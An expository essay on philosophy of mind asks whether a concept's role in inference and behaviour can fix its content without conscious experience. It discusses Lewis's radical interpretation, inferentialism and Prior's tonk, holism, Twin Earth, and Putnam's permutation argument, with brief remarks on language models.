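# Can the roles that concepts play in inference and behaviour fix what they mean, without conscious experience?

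## What does it mean to fix the content of a concept?

A person who adds up a bill and thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125 has a thought about two numbers, an operation on them and the result. Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality. The content of the thought is what it represents as being the case, and this gives the thought truth conditions, the conditions under which it is true. This thought is true because 68 and 57 do sum to 125. If the person had meant some other operation by "plus", the same words could have expressed a falsehood. Whatever makes the thought about addition, rather than that other operation, fixes the content of the person's concept. Philosophers have given several kinds of answer to what this is, and they have long disputed whether the way a person uses a concept is enough or conscious experience is also needed.

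*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sets out a standard view on which a proposition such as "68 plus 57 is 125" consists of concepts, and a thinker can take various attitudes to it, such as believing it, doubting it or wanting it to be true. Beliefs and desires are therefore called "propositional attitudes". Each concept refers to something. The concept PLUS refers to the function that takes any two whole numbers to their sum. This function amounts to an infinite set of triples, including (2, 2, 4) and (68, 57, 125), and nobody will ever consider more than a tiny share of them.

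There is more to a concept's content than what it refers to. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, compared the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every creature with one organ has the other, the two phrases are true of exactly the same things (they have the same extension), but they still differ in meaning. Chalmers, in his lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, says he sometimes uses "concept" for a content and sometimes for the mental representation that has the content. We can ask what gives a concept its content only in the second sense, where a concept is something in the thinker that, rather like a word, might have meant something else.

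Three kinds of fact about the person with the bill seem relevant. The first concerns dispositions, which are standing tendencies to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The person is disposed to answer 125 when asked for the sum of 68 and 57, even if nobody ever asks. The second concerns inferences, such as concluding that two halls have 125 chairs in all after learning that one has 68 and the other 57. Chalmers uses "inference" broadly, to include the step from seeing something to believing it and the step from belief and desire to intention. A concept's inferential role is the pattern of inferences that lead to and from thoughts containing it. The third concerns phenomenal consciousness, which is experience in the sense that there is something it is like to have it, as with a toothache. Doing a sum may involve some of this, if only a voice in the head or an image of digits,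 but whether there is also an experience of thinking about addition as such is disputed.

Semantics asks what content a concept such as PLUS has, and metasemantics asks what gives it that content. Chalmers illustrates the difference with the sign "+". It is a semantic claim that the sign means addition, and a metasemantic claim that it means addition because of the way a community uses it. Two people can agree completely about what a concept's content is and disagree completely about why it has that content. To say that certain facts fix a concept's content is to make the metasemantic claim that those facts give the concept this content and no other. Fixing content is easy to confuse with providing evidence of it. A test may show a teacher that a pupil means addition by "plus", but the test is not what gives the pupil's word that meaning.

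### Lewis's problem

The American philosopher David Lewis gave the metasemantic question what is probably its best-known form. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and nothing about Karl's mind. These facts cover Karl's movements, the light and sound that reach him, the masses and charges of his particles, his whole history, and what would have happened had things gone differently, which includes his dispositions. From them the interpreter must "solve for the rest": what Karl believes and desires, expressed in his language and in ours, and what the sentences of his language mean. Lewis used the interpreter only as a dramatic device for asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anybody could find them out.

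The question presupposes that the physical facts determine the rest, at least so far as anything does. Two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe, and where the physical facts leave something undetermined, no further fact settles it. Lewis called this a minimal materialism. A philosopher who takes experience to be something over and above the physical would want to add it to the data.

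Lewis used six principles to get from the physical facts about Karl to Karl's mind, and he thought they all came from common sense about persons. Charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and wanting roughly what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. Rationalization requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Truthfulness connects attitudes with speech, so that if a sentence of Karl's means that a lion is present, he should want not to utter it unless there is a lion, and should believe that others want the same. Generativity requires that the meanings of sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. Manifestation requires that Karl's beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say. The Triangle Principle requires that his beliefs be the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

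*Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory* (Pautz 2021) describes Karl, who is confident that 68 plus 57 will always make 125. His case shows how the principles might work. Suppose he buys two things, priced at 68 and 57 coins, and counts out 125. Rationalization favours crediting him with the belief that the two prices come to 125 and a wish to pay what he owes. But a belief that they come to 5, together with a wish to overpay by 120, would rationalize the same movements. Charity counts against that reading, and so presumably would Karl's other purchases. Beliefs have to be settled by the whole pattern of behaviour, because one can always adjust the desire to make a different belief fit a single action.

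Lewis was inclined to start with the attitudes, treating speech as behaviour to be explained by reasons like any other, and to work out the meanings of words only afterwards. Donald Davidson, whose work prompted Lewis's paper, had started with language. Chalmers sees a further difference that matters for machines, which is that Davidson's interpreter can use only behaviour as evidence, whereas Lewis's may also examine the mechanism inside.

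Lewis conceded that the principles leave some indeterminacy. Where no interpretation satisfies every principle, several compromises may be equally good. He also conceded that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of the words in them. This is awkward for anyone interested in concepts, since PLUS is part of a thought in much the way that "plus" is part of a sentence. But he refused to accept that two interpretations might satisfy all the principles perfectly and still differ on Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that this could happen, Lewis would conclude that we had overlooked a principle. He labelled this position "Credo", and a critic need not share his faith in it.

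Karl need not be human, or even alive. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, compared him to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. One of its hardware states counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the causal role that state plays in the machine. A defective 58C in the same hardware state still has that number in the register, because the interpretation depends on the kind of machine, not on the individual calculator. Few people would say a pocket calculator has experiences. But one may wonder whether its state represents a number in the way Karl's thought does, or only because engineers designed it and users read it that way.

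The same doubt arises over language models. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, that predicts the next token in a text. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a token as a word or a piece of a word from a vocabulary that stays fixed once training begins. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary; the program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The model's weights are the strengths of the connections between units, and its activations are the values that the units take while it processes a particular text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first train a model on enormous amounts of data, adjusting the weights whenever its predictions are wrong, and then refine it by rewarding outputs that people prefer or answers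 that they can check. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) notes that the weights do not change while the model is in use.

### Five families of answer

Chalmers sorts the main attempts to explain intentionality into five families and gives a deliberately crude version of each, mostly using the mental symbol CAT as the example.

Causal theorists, such as Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor, explain the content of a mental state by what causes it. Crudely, the concept CAT refers to cats if cats typically cause it to occur. Teleological theorists, such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, appeal to the function of a cognitive system, which they usually explain by its evolutionary history. For them, CAT refers to cats if cats cause it when the system is working as it evolved to work.

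Interpretivists, such as Davidson and Lewis, hold that a state has whatever content the best interpretation of the thinker as a whole gives it. The concept CAT refers to cats if reading it that way makes the most sense of what the thinker does. Inferentialists, from Rudolf Carnap in the 1930s to Ned Block and Robert Brandom, hold that a concept gets its content from its role in inference. A symbol AND means conjunction if the thinker infers "P AND Q" from P and Q together, and infers each of them from "P AND Q". Phenomenal theorists, such as Terry Horgan, John Tienson and David Pitt, explain content in terms of consciousness. On their view, an experience of a red square is about a red square because of what it is like to have it, and some of them say the same of the experience of thinking.

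Causal theories have trouble explaining thoughts about addition because, on most views of mathematics, the addition function, unlike a cat, causes nothing. Chalmers finds causal, teleological and phenomenal theories promising for perception but close to hopeless for concepts such as those of mathematics or democracy. Interpretivism and inferentialism look better for these concepts, but as theories of all content they don't rule out enough candidate meanings.

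Philosophers disagree about what grounds intentionality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 35% of 717 respondents accepted or leaned towards a causal or teleological account, 15% an interpretational one, 13% a phenomenal one and 9% an inferential one, while 14% took intentionality to be primitive, with no deeper explanation. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 29% fell under "other". Inferentialism was the least popular of the named options, though many interpretivists also think a thinker's reasoning plays a large part in fixing content.

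### Twin Earth

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* calls a content narrow if it depends only on the thinker's intrinsic properties, so that any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it. Wide (or broad) content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings.

The standard argument for wide content is Putnam's. He imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, an English speaker of that year, has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his counterpart's refers to XYZ. Other philosophers extended the point from words to thoughts. They argued that Oscar believes that water is wet, but his counterpart,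 who has never come across water, does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a flaw in this example. Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men cannot be exact duplicates. Putnam's other cases avoid this problem. He could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms, because other speakers knew the difference. Tyler Burge gave a similar example of a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. The belief is false, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. If his community had used the word "arthritis" for rheumatic complaints generally, the patient, in the same internal condition, would have had a different belief, possibly a true one.

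Some philosophers conclude that nearly all content is wide, others that many thoughts have both wide and narrow content, and a few that the examples fail. In the PhilPeople results, 58% of 1,514 respondents favoured externalism about mental content and 26% favoured internalism. Lewis was looking for narrow content, the content of the belief "in the head" that governs behaviour. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's strategy the most explicit and developed of its kind, but doubts that anyone needs narrow content.

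Putnam's Twin Earth argument works against theories on which roles inside the head fix content, but it also works against theories on which experience does. His duplicates have the same sense data as well as the same dispositions, yet only one of them thinks of water. Defenders of either theory must therefore bring in the surroundings or settle for narrow content, the kind that the duplicates share. Addition is a cleaner test because the sum of 68 and 57 does not vary from planet to planet. Local chemistry is therefore unlikely to be what makes a thought about addition. Other people may still matter, since a child who has half learned the word "plus" perhaps means by it what the teacher means.

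### Three questions in one

Whether roles can fix content without experience depends first on whether content is determinate, meaning that a concept such as PLUS has exactly one correct interpretation. Saul Kripke questioned this with "quus", an invented function that matches addition on every sum a person has done so far but gives different answers elsewhere. If there is no fact about which of the two functions someone means, a theory on which roles leave this open is correct on this point.

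If there is a fact about what a concept means, whether roles determine it depends largely on what counts as a role. Roles might include only the steps from thought to thought, or also perception and action, and perhaps the habits of other speakers. Lewis's principles bring in more than roles in any of these senses, since Charity requires an interpreter to prefer some contents to others because they are more reasonable.

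If roles do not fully fix a concept's content, something other than experience might fix the rest, such as causal links to the world or evolutionary function. Stalnaker describes another candidate, which is that some properties are more natural than others and a correct interpretation favours them. Lewis adopted this view in the 1980s, when he saw that an interpreter with no further constraint can find a way to make almost any consistent theory true. Anyone who argues that only experience can fix content has to rule out all of these alternatives and explain how experience fixes it. Pautz, who thinks that experience does part of this, complains that proponents of the idea have not adequately explained how. Even a successful argument would not necessarily refute the role theorist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) observes that consciousness might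 itself reduce to conceptual role, in which case both theories would be true.

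## How is a concept's role in inference supposed to give it content?

Inferentialists usually begin with "and", the word for which their theory works best. Murzi and Steinberger's survey *Inferentialism* (2015) gives the two standard rules for it. The introduction rule lets a thinker infer "P and Q" from P together with Q, and the elimination rule lets her infer either of them from "P and Q". It would be odd to say that a pupil who had mastered both rules still did not understand "and". It is also hard to think of anything else that could give the word its meaning, since nothing in the world typically causes people to say "and" in the way that cats cause them to say "cat".

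These rules govern which conclusions to draw from which premises, whereas a content has truth conditions. To derive truth conditions from the rules, we must also assume that the rules preserve truth, meaning that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Suppose P and Q are both true. The introduction rule leads from them to "P and Q", so "P and Q" must also be true. Now suppose P is false. If "P and Q" were true, the elimination rule would lead from it to P, which is false, so "P and Q" must be false. The same reasoning applies if Q is false.

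| P | Q | "P and Q" | Rule that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | introduction |
| true | false | false | elimination (to Q) |
| false | true | false | elimination (to P) |
| false | false | false | elimination (to either) |

This is the ordinary truth table for "and", and no other table fits the rules. The derivation does not refer to experience, but it does assume that P and Q already have truth conditions. It therefore explains how a role can make new contents out of old ones, but not how any thought comes to be true or false in the first place. Chalmers accepts this limit and holds that a small number of basic contents come from some other source.

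The premise that rules of inference ought to preserve truth also needs a defence. In *Inferential Roles and Truth*, Vonlanthen calls inferentialists "modest" if they keep truth as an explanatory notion, and complains that their premise appears to lack any foundation in the literature. It doesn't hold for every pattern of inference people follow, because people often reason badly.

### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a connective called "tonk" to show that rules of inference cannot create a meaning by themselves. Its introduction rule, like one for "or", lets us infer "P tonk Q" from P, whatever Q says. Its elimination rule, like one for "and", lets us infer Q from "P tonk Q". Since grass is green, the first rule lets us infer "grass is green tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from this the second lets us infer that the moon is made of cheese. Anyone who accepts a single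 claim can therefore prove every other claim. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* explains, the apparent moral is that we must know what a connective means before we can judge which inferences are right for it. If so, those inferences can't give it its meaning.

Anyone who requires rules to preserve truth can reject tonk. When P is true and Q is false, the introduction rule makes "P tonk Q" true and the elimination rule makes it false, so tonk has no truth table. But a philosopher who hopes to explain truth in terms of roles would prefer a test stated only in terms of the rules. In 1962 Nuel Belnap proposed that a new word's rules should be conservative, meaning that they shouldn't let us prove anything in the old vocabulary that we couldn't prove before. Tonk fails this test because its rules let us prove "the moon is made of cheese", which doesn't contain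 the word "tonk" and which we couldn't prove before.

Another test goes back to a remark that Gerhard Gentzen made in 1934. He regarded a symbol's introduction rule as a kind of definition, and its elimination rule as drawing out the consequences of that definition. Michael Dummett and Dag Prawitz later made this more precise. Suppose someone proves P, proves Q, joins them into "P and Q" and then extracts P. She already had a proof of P, so we can cut out the detour. We can't do this with tonk, because someone who goes from P to "P tonk Q" to Q never had a proof of Q. Tonk's elimination rule is therefore too strong for its introduction rule. An elimination rule can also be too weak, so a second check is whether what it lets us extract is enough to rebuild the original statement. "And" passes this check, because we can extract P and Q separately from "P and Q" and then join them again. Rules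 that pass both checks are in "harmony".

Harmony may exclude too much. Classical logic allows us to go from "not not P" to P, and this rule does not harmonise with the usual introduction rule for "not". Dummett and others concluded that the classical rule is defective. Murzi and Steinberger reply that classical logic is harmonious too if we write down rules for denying statements as well as for asserting them, which suggests that the verdict depends partly on how we present a logic. Some logicians would even accept tonk. *The Meaning of Tonk* sides with David Ripley in holding that such connectives do have a meaning. The disastrous proof chains two steps together, and a logic that restricts chaining can block it. So tonk shows at most that some sets of rules fail to give a word a content, and inferentialists can say which ones by appealing only to the rules.

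### From "and" to "red"

Chalmers traces modern inferentialism to Carnap's *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934). Wilfrid Sellars, who often gets the credit, published his first paper on the subject in 1953, largely as a response to Carnap. Sellars recognised that the use of a word such as "red" goes beyond its relations to other words. He therefore included "language-entry" moves, such as going from the sight of a tomato to the statement that it is red, and "language-departure" moves from words to action.

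Perception alone is not enough to give someone the concept of red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a thermostat also responds reliably to its surroundings, yet understands nothing. To have the concept, a person must also know that red things are coloured and that they are not blue. Reference alone is not enough either, because somebody can believe that table salt dissolves and doubt that sodium chloride does, although these are the same stuff. The obvious difference between the two concepts is what the person is prepared to infer from each.

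Another argument comes from how people learn scientific terms. In an article reprinted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, Block observes that students of mechanics don't learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in more familiar words, because no such definitions exist. They learn the terms together, by using them to solve problems. These arguments all suggest that inference helps fix content, but none shows that inference alone is enough.

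### Where a role ends

Gilbert Harman held that the basic use of symbols is in calculation, such as adding up a column of figures, rather than in telling other people the result. In his essay, excerpted by the University of Hong Kong, a concept's content depends on its role in perception, in inference and in the reasoning that leads to action. He assigned roles to concepts rather than to whole thoughts because most possible thoughts never occur to anybody. For example, the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has no regular use, but the concepts in it do, and their uses are enough to give the belief its content.

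Harman's conceptual roles include relations to things in the world, even past and future things, so the redness of actual tomatoes is part of the role of RED. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, called such roles "long-armed" and preferred "short-armed" ones that stop at the skin. For Block, a conceptual role is a causal role in the reasoning and decisions that come between sensory input and bodily movement. It excludes a thought's other effects. *Semantics, conceptual role* (Block 1998) gives the example of happy thoughts, which may be good for the immune system, but this effect has nothing to do with what they mean.

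He gave an example of such a role. Suppose a thinker's brain contains the sentence "FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". The arrow means "if ... then" if the sentence has the right effects in combination with others. Together with "FELIX IS A CAT", it tends to produce "FELIX IS AN ANIMAL". Together with "FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL", it tends to produce "FELIX IS NOT A CAT" and to prevent "FELIX IS A CAT". If the question arises whether Felix is an animal, the sentence with the arrow tends to start a search for "FELIX IS A CAT". We can describe these effects mechanically, without first saying what any of the symbols mean.

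Block argued against long-armed roles, which extend beyond the skin, with a story about a traveller from Earth who lands on Twin Earth, comes down in a lake of XYZ and radios home that he is surrounded by water. His word "water" is then connected to XYZ through everything he sees and does, so on Harman's view his message should be true. Harman agreed with Putnam that it is false, and therefore said that what counts is the substance to which the traveller normally applies the word. To explain how Putnam could refer to elms without being able to recognise one, Harman counted the role of "elm" in experts' minds as part of its role for Putnam. Block thought that this built a theory of reference into the role. If we limit the role to what happens inside the skin, he said, we are left with his own theory plus a separate theory of reference.

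On Block's "two-factor" theory, a concept's role inside the head gives it narrow content, and something else, perhaps a causal connection, gives it reference. The role doesn't fix reference, because "water" has the same role for Oscar and his twin and refers to different liquids. Block did claim, however, that the role determines what sort of thing reference is. Suppose we learned that Moses was an Egyptian fig merchant who made up the stories about the burning bush. We would say that Moses never did those things, not that there was no Moses. Our readiness to say so is part of the role of names in our thinking, and according to Block it makes a name refer to the person with the right causal link to it, not to whoever fits the stories. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, objects that this only tells us which theory of reference is correct, not how a thinker's thoughts come to be about Moses or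 water. Block could answer that the external factor explains this, but then the role explains less than the name "conceptual role semantics" suggests.

Block had earlier argued that no account in terms of causal roles could explain experience, but in the 1986 paper he was willing to suppose that one could explain thought. He saw that this might commit him to the possibility of "zombies", beings who have all our beliefs, including the belief that they are in pain, but feel nothing. If zombies are possible, a thought can have its content without any experience. Block did not assert that they are possible, and he acknowledged that if his view committed him to this, he would have to answer Sydney Shoemaker's arguments that they are not. He was offering a theory of human thought only, and no longer trying to characterise intentionality in general.

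### What people infer and what they ought to infer

In Block's example, the arrow gets its meaning from what tends to happen in the thinker's head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Block, Harman and Paul Horwich as "naturalists", who define roles by the transitions that people regularly make or are disposed to make. "Normativists", of whom Robert Brandom is the best known, define roles by the transitions that people ought to make or are allowed to make. Nearly everyone agrees that if "cat" means cat, we ought to apply it only to cats. Normativists think the correctness of certain uses explains the word's meaning, rather than the other way round.

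Brandom begins with the practice of making assertions. On his account, the content of a sentence depends on what would entitle someone to assert it, what else she commits herself to by asserting it, and which claims are incompatible with it. He then explains the content of words by what they contribute to sentences. Fodor and Lepore think this order is the wrong way round, and that there could be minds that can think of things but cannot think that anything is the case. On Brandom's account, such a mind would have no contents.

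Neither Brandom nor Horwich claims that roles fix reference in the sense that worries their critics. Horwich holds a minimal view of truth, on which there is nothing more to the notion than our acceptance of statements such as "the proposition that snow is white is true if and only if snow is white". On this view, once use has given a sentence its meaning, nothing further is needed to give it a truth condition. Brandom regards "true" and "refers" as devices for making explicit what is already going on in a conversation. These positions remove the need for a further link between words and things, but only for people who accept that truth and reference involve no more than this.

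Of the inferentialists so far, Christopher Peacocke comes closest to claiming that roles fix reference. He explains having a concept partly by the inferences that a thinker finds "primitively compelling", such as the step from P and Q to "P and Q". He then adds a "determination theory", which gives the rule for getting from a concept's role to what it refers to. For "and", the rule is to choose the truth table on which the compelling inferences preserve truth. Chalmers notes that Peacocke also presupposes a layer of perceptual content that the roles build on and that does not come from inference.

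Block did not choose between actual and ideal inferences, and the choice is hard. Many gamblers infer from a long run of red that black is due. If we include this inference in the role of their concept of chance, a fallacy helps fix the concept's content. If we leave it out, we need a standard of good reasoning and an account of where that standard comes from.

### Which inferences count?

A theorist must also decide how many of a concept's inferences contribute to its content. Suppose they all do. If you infer that an animal is dangerous because it is a tiger, and I don't, then our concepts have different roles and we mean different things by "tiger". Since no two people have exactly the same beliefs, it seems to follow that no two people share any concept. This is an extreme form of holism, the view that a concept's content depends on its place in the whole network of inferences. Fodor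 and Lepore argue in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that nobody could then translate anything, contradict anybody or change their mind. Murzi and Steinberger add that my grasp of "measurable cardinal", a term from set theory, would depend on whether I see that if Puck is a cat, Puck is an animal.

Block responded by replacing talk of same and different meanings with degrees of similarity, just as decision theorists replaced the choice between believing and not believing with degrees of belief. Two people's concepts of a tiger could then be similar enough for conversation. But this similarity is hard to measure. We would presumably count the inferences that both people make, but to say that they make the same inference, we must already know that the concepts in it are the same.

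Fodor and Lepore also argue from the way meanings combine. We can understand phrases we have never heard because their meanings depend on the meanings of their words and on the grammar. Suppose someone knows that most cows are gentle and most brown things are harmless, but that nearly all of the few brown cows are fierce. She would infer danger from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or from "cow". The role of the phrase seems to depend on her beliefs about brown cows as well as on the roles of the two words. If meanings combine in the way needed to understand new phrases and roles do not, then meanings are not roles.

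How much this proves depends on what we require of a theory of meaning. McCullagh distinguishes requiring that the theory can be finitely stated from the stronger requirement that its statements concern only single words. The usual argument, that nobody could learn a language without a finite theory, supports the weaker requirement. A finite theory might well include a separate clause for the phrase "brown cow".

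Fodor and Lepore allow that inferentialists could avoid the problem by counting only analytic inferences, those that are valid because of what the words mean. The inference from "brown cow" to "animal" would count, but the inference to "dangerous" would not. However, W. V. Quine had argued that evidence could lead us to revise any statement, and many philosophers concluded that no principled line separates analytic truths from other truths. Fodor and Lepore therefore argue that we cannot accept inferentialism while also holding that the meanings of phrases are built from the meanings of their words and that no such line exists. They don't say outright which of these three claims we should reject, though they suspect that Quine was right.

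In *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Boghossian disputes that inferentialism must be false if Quine's conclusion is true. In other work, summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the analytic/synthetic distinction raises a problem for every theory of meaning. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, we can turn "all bachelors are unmarried men" into the logical truth "all unmarried men are unmarried men". So if there are no facts about which sentences are analytic, there are no facts about which words are synonyms, and it is then hard to see how there could be facts about meaning.

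The argument leaves open whether there are enough analytic inferences to give concepts their content. Block thought there were not. If we drop the inference from "cat" to "probably able to purr", along with everything else we have merely found out about cats, the remaining inferences are much the same for "cat" as for "dog". He noticed that some cognitive scientists seemed to want to take the meanings of words for sensations from sensory content, and to define all other words by their connections to these. Block called this a mixed theory, because it no longer explains all narrow content by roles.

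### Does the content come first?

When a woman hears that it is cold and wet outside and concludes that it is wet, she seems to do so because of what "and" means. It then looks circular to say that "and" has this meaning because she draws such conclusions. An inferentialist can reply that we talk about chess in the same way. A piece moves diagonally because it is a bishop, but it is a bishop because the rules have it move diagonally. This is not a problem as long as we can state the rule without using the word "bishop".

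Davidson thought it empty to say that meaning is use without specifying which use, and he thought any helpful specification would bring meaning back in. Block admitted that describing roles in purely causal terms was daunting, but no more so than rival projects such as a causal theory of reference. His example of an arrow shows what such a description would look like for one simple symbol, but ordinary words are harder. A person who understands "bachelor" is supposedly disposed to go from "he is an unmarried man" to "he is a bachelor", but she might not do so if she wanted to mislead somebody, or suspected that the man had married in the past hour. We could say that she would draw the inference in ideal conditions, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unlikely that anyone could describe those conditions without mentioning meaning or content.

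Normativists face a similar question when they appeal to the correct use of a word, since the correct use seems to be the one that fits the word's meaning. Some try to explain correctness by what counts as good evidence for a claim. Others see no need to explain meaning in more basic terms. Their theories still don't appeal to conscious experience, but they no longer derive content from facts that we could state without mentioning content.

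There is also reason to doubt that understanding could always come before inference. If a thinker had to see that her premises supported her conclusion before drawing it, she would need to reason from what she saw to the conclusion, then see that this reasoning was sound, and so on without end. Boghossian concludes that we can blamelessly make some "blind" inferences, which we have not first justified, because being ready to make them is part of having the concepts involved.

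Wittgenstein had a related worry that whatever accompanies a word in the mind may not settle how to apply the word. A mental picture of a cat, for example, doesn't settle how to apply "cat", because we could apply the picture in various ways too. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have to explain why the experience of thinking would settle how to apply a word when a picture doesn't.

### People who don't draw the inferences

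In Burge's example, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. His doctor infers that an ailment in the thigh cannot be arthritis, but the patient does not. If each person's inferences fixed the content of his own concept, the two would not be talking about the same disease, and the patient's belief might be true. The usual reply is that the patient defers to people who know more, so content still comes from inferential roles, but from those of the whole community rather than of one person. Not everybody can defer, however, so the standard must come from the doctors' own use of the word or from facts about the joints.

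Timothy Williamson raised a harder case with "Boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Dummett had suggested that its meaning consists of two rules of inference: from "he is German" to "he is Boche", and from "he is Boche" to "he is cruel". Most of us would never reason this way, so if these rules gave the word its meaning, we would not understand it. But we do understand it, which is why we find it offensive. Saying that we defer to the bigots about what the word means doesn't solve this problem.

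One reply is that Dummett's rules for "Boche" fail Belnap's test, because they would let us infer "Merkel is cruel" from "Merkel is German". On this view "Boche" means the same as "German", and the insult comes from its associations. Williamson answers that decent people are still unwilling to go from "German" to "Boche". A normativist can say that the step is linguistically correct and that people refuse to take it for moral reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who defines roles by dispositions cannot give this reply. Perhaps they can, if decent people silently recognise that the word would apply and are disposed only not to use it.

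Even people who understand "and" do not always infer a conjunction from its parts. Suppose an author makes 100 independent claims in a book and is 99% sure of each. The chance that all of them are true is about 37%. She may accept each claim but refuse to accept the conjunction of all 100, and nobody would say she fails to understand "and". Harman, who credited this difficulty to Scott Soames, replied that high probability is not enough for belief and that other considerations can override a disposition to infer. One could also reply that the author still agrees that the conjunction would be true if all the claims were. Her concept would then depend on what she takes to follow from what, not on which beliefs she ends up with. But taking one thing to follow from another is already a state with content, so this second reply brings back the charge of circularity.

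## Can the same inferential role fit different contents?

Even if an inferentialist can describe a concept's role without mentioning its content, and can say which inferences belong to that role, she still has to show that the role fits only one content. Chalmers doubts that roles alone can single out one content, because it is easy to shuffle the contents of many concepts without changing any of their inferential roles. Putnam gave the best-known argument that such shuffling is possible.

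### Three sprinters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* illustrates the argument with the sprinters Usain Bolt, Asafa Powell and Justin Gatlin. Bolt and Powell are Jamaican and Gatlin is not. We add that Bolt is the fastest of the three and Gatlin the slowest. An interpretation gives each name an object and each predicate an extension, the set of things the predicate is true of. The extension of "faster than" is a set of ordered pairs, with the faster runner first.

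We can now replace Bolt with Gatlin, Powell with Bolt, and Gatlin with Powell, both in what the names refer to and in the extensions of the predicates.

| Expression | Standard interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bolt" | Bolt | Gatlin |
| "Powell" | Powell | Bolt |
| "Gatlin" | Gatlin | Powell |
| "Jamaican" | Bolt, Powell | Gatlin, Bolt |
| "faster than" | (Bolt, Powell), (Bolt, Gatlin), (Powell, Gatlin) | (Gatlin, Bolt), (Gatlin, Powell), (Bolt, Powell) |

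On the shifted interpretation, "Bolt is Jamaican" stays true, because "Bolt" refers to Gatlin and Gatlin is in the new extension of "Jamaican". "Gatlin is Jamaican" stays false, because "Gatlin" refers to Powell, who is not in that extension. "Bolt is faster than Powell" is true because the pair (Gatlin, Bolt) is in the new extension of "faster than". This small language has twelve simple sentences, three with "Jamaican" and nine with "faster than", and all of them keep their truth values.

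The same thing happens with any number of objects. Let π be a permutation, a function from the domain to itself that reaches every object exactly once. On the new interpretation, a name that referred to a refers to π(a), and a relation holds between π(a) and π(b) exactly when it held between a and b on the old one. Each simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So do sentences built with "not", "and" and "or", because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" also keep theirs, because π reaches every object, so checking π(a) for each a checks the whole domain.

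Since no sentence changes its truth value, an inference that preserves truth on one interpretation preserves it on the other. The thinker's dispositions also stay the same, because we have changed only our account of what her words refer to.

The argument also applies to the person adding up a bill. Suppose π swaps 5 and 125 and leaves every other number alone. "125" then refers to 5, and "plus" refers to a function that takes 68 and 57 to 5. The sentence "68 plus 57 is 125" remains true, and so does "2 plus 3 is 5", in which "5" now refers to 125. Unlike Kripke's quus, this reinterpretation doesn't change the right answer to any sum.

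One might reply that the shifted interpretation preserves truth values but not truth conditions. If Bolt had been born in Texas, the sentence "Bolt is Jamaican" would have been false, but Gatlin might still have belonged to the set that the shifted interpretation assigns to "Jamaican". Putnam answered by choosing a separate permutation for each way the world might have been. In his example, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in any situation where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words keep their usual referents. Where no cat is on a mat, they refer to kinds of thing that are never on one another. "A cat is on a mat" is then true in exactly the situations where it was true before.

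Vann McGee objected that a name should refer to the same thing in every situation, which rules out many of these schemes. We could meet this objection by using one permutation everywhere, but only if the same things exist in every situation, and sprinters, for example, might never have been born. On most views, though, numbers exist in every situation, so the objection doesn't rule out using a permutation to reinterpret thoughts about addition.

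### Swapping concepts and swapping referents

A weaker argument, easily confused with this one, relies on symmetries between concepts. It treats a person's concepts as nodes in a network, linked by her beliefs and inferences. Suppose all she believes about the sprinters is that Bolt and Powell are Jamaican and Gatlin is not. Her concepts BOLT and POWELL then have the same place in the network, so we could swap them without changing its pattern. If she learns that Bolt is faster than Powell, the swap would change it. A normal adult has so many beliefs that her network probably has few symmetries, if any. We could then pick out each concept by its place, and perhaps match it with the concept in the same place in someone else's network, as some researchers try to do with people and language models.

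But we can shift the referents even when the network is asymmetrical. The table above includes "faster than", which gives each sprinter's name a different role, but the shifted interpretation still works. Numbers are an even clearer case. They start at 0 and each has exactly one successor, so no number could take another's place in the pattern, yet we could still swap what "5" and "125" refer to. Asymmetry distinguishes a thinker's concepts from one another, but it doesn't connect any of them to the world.

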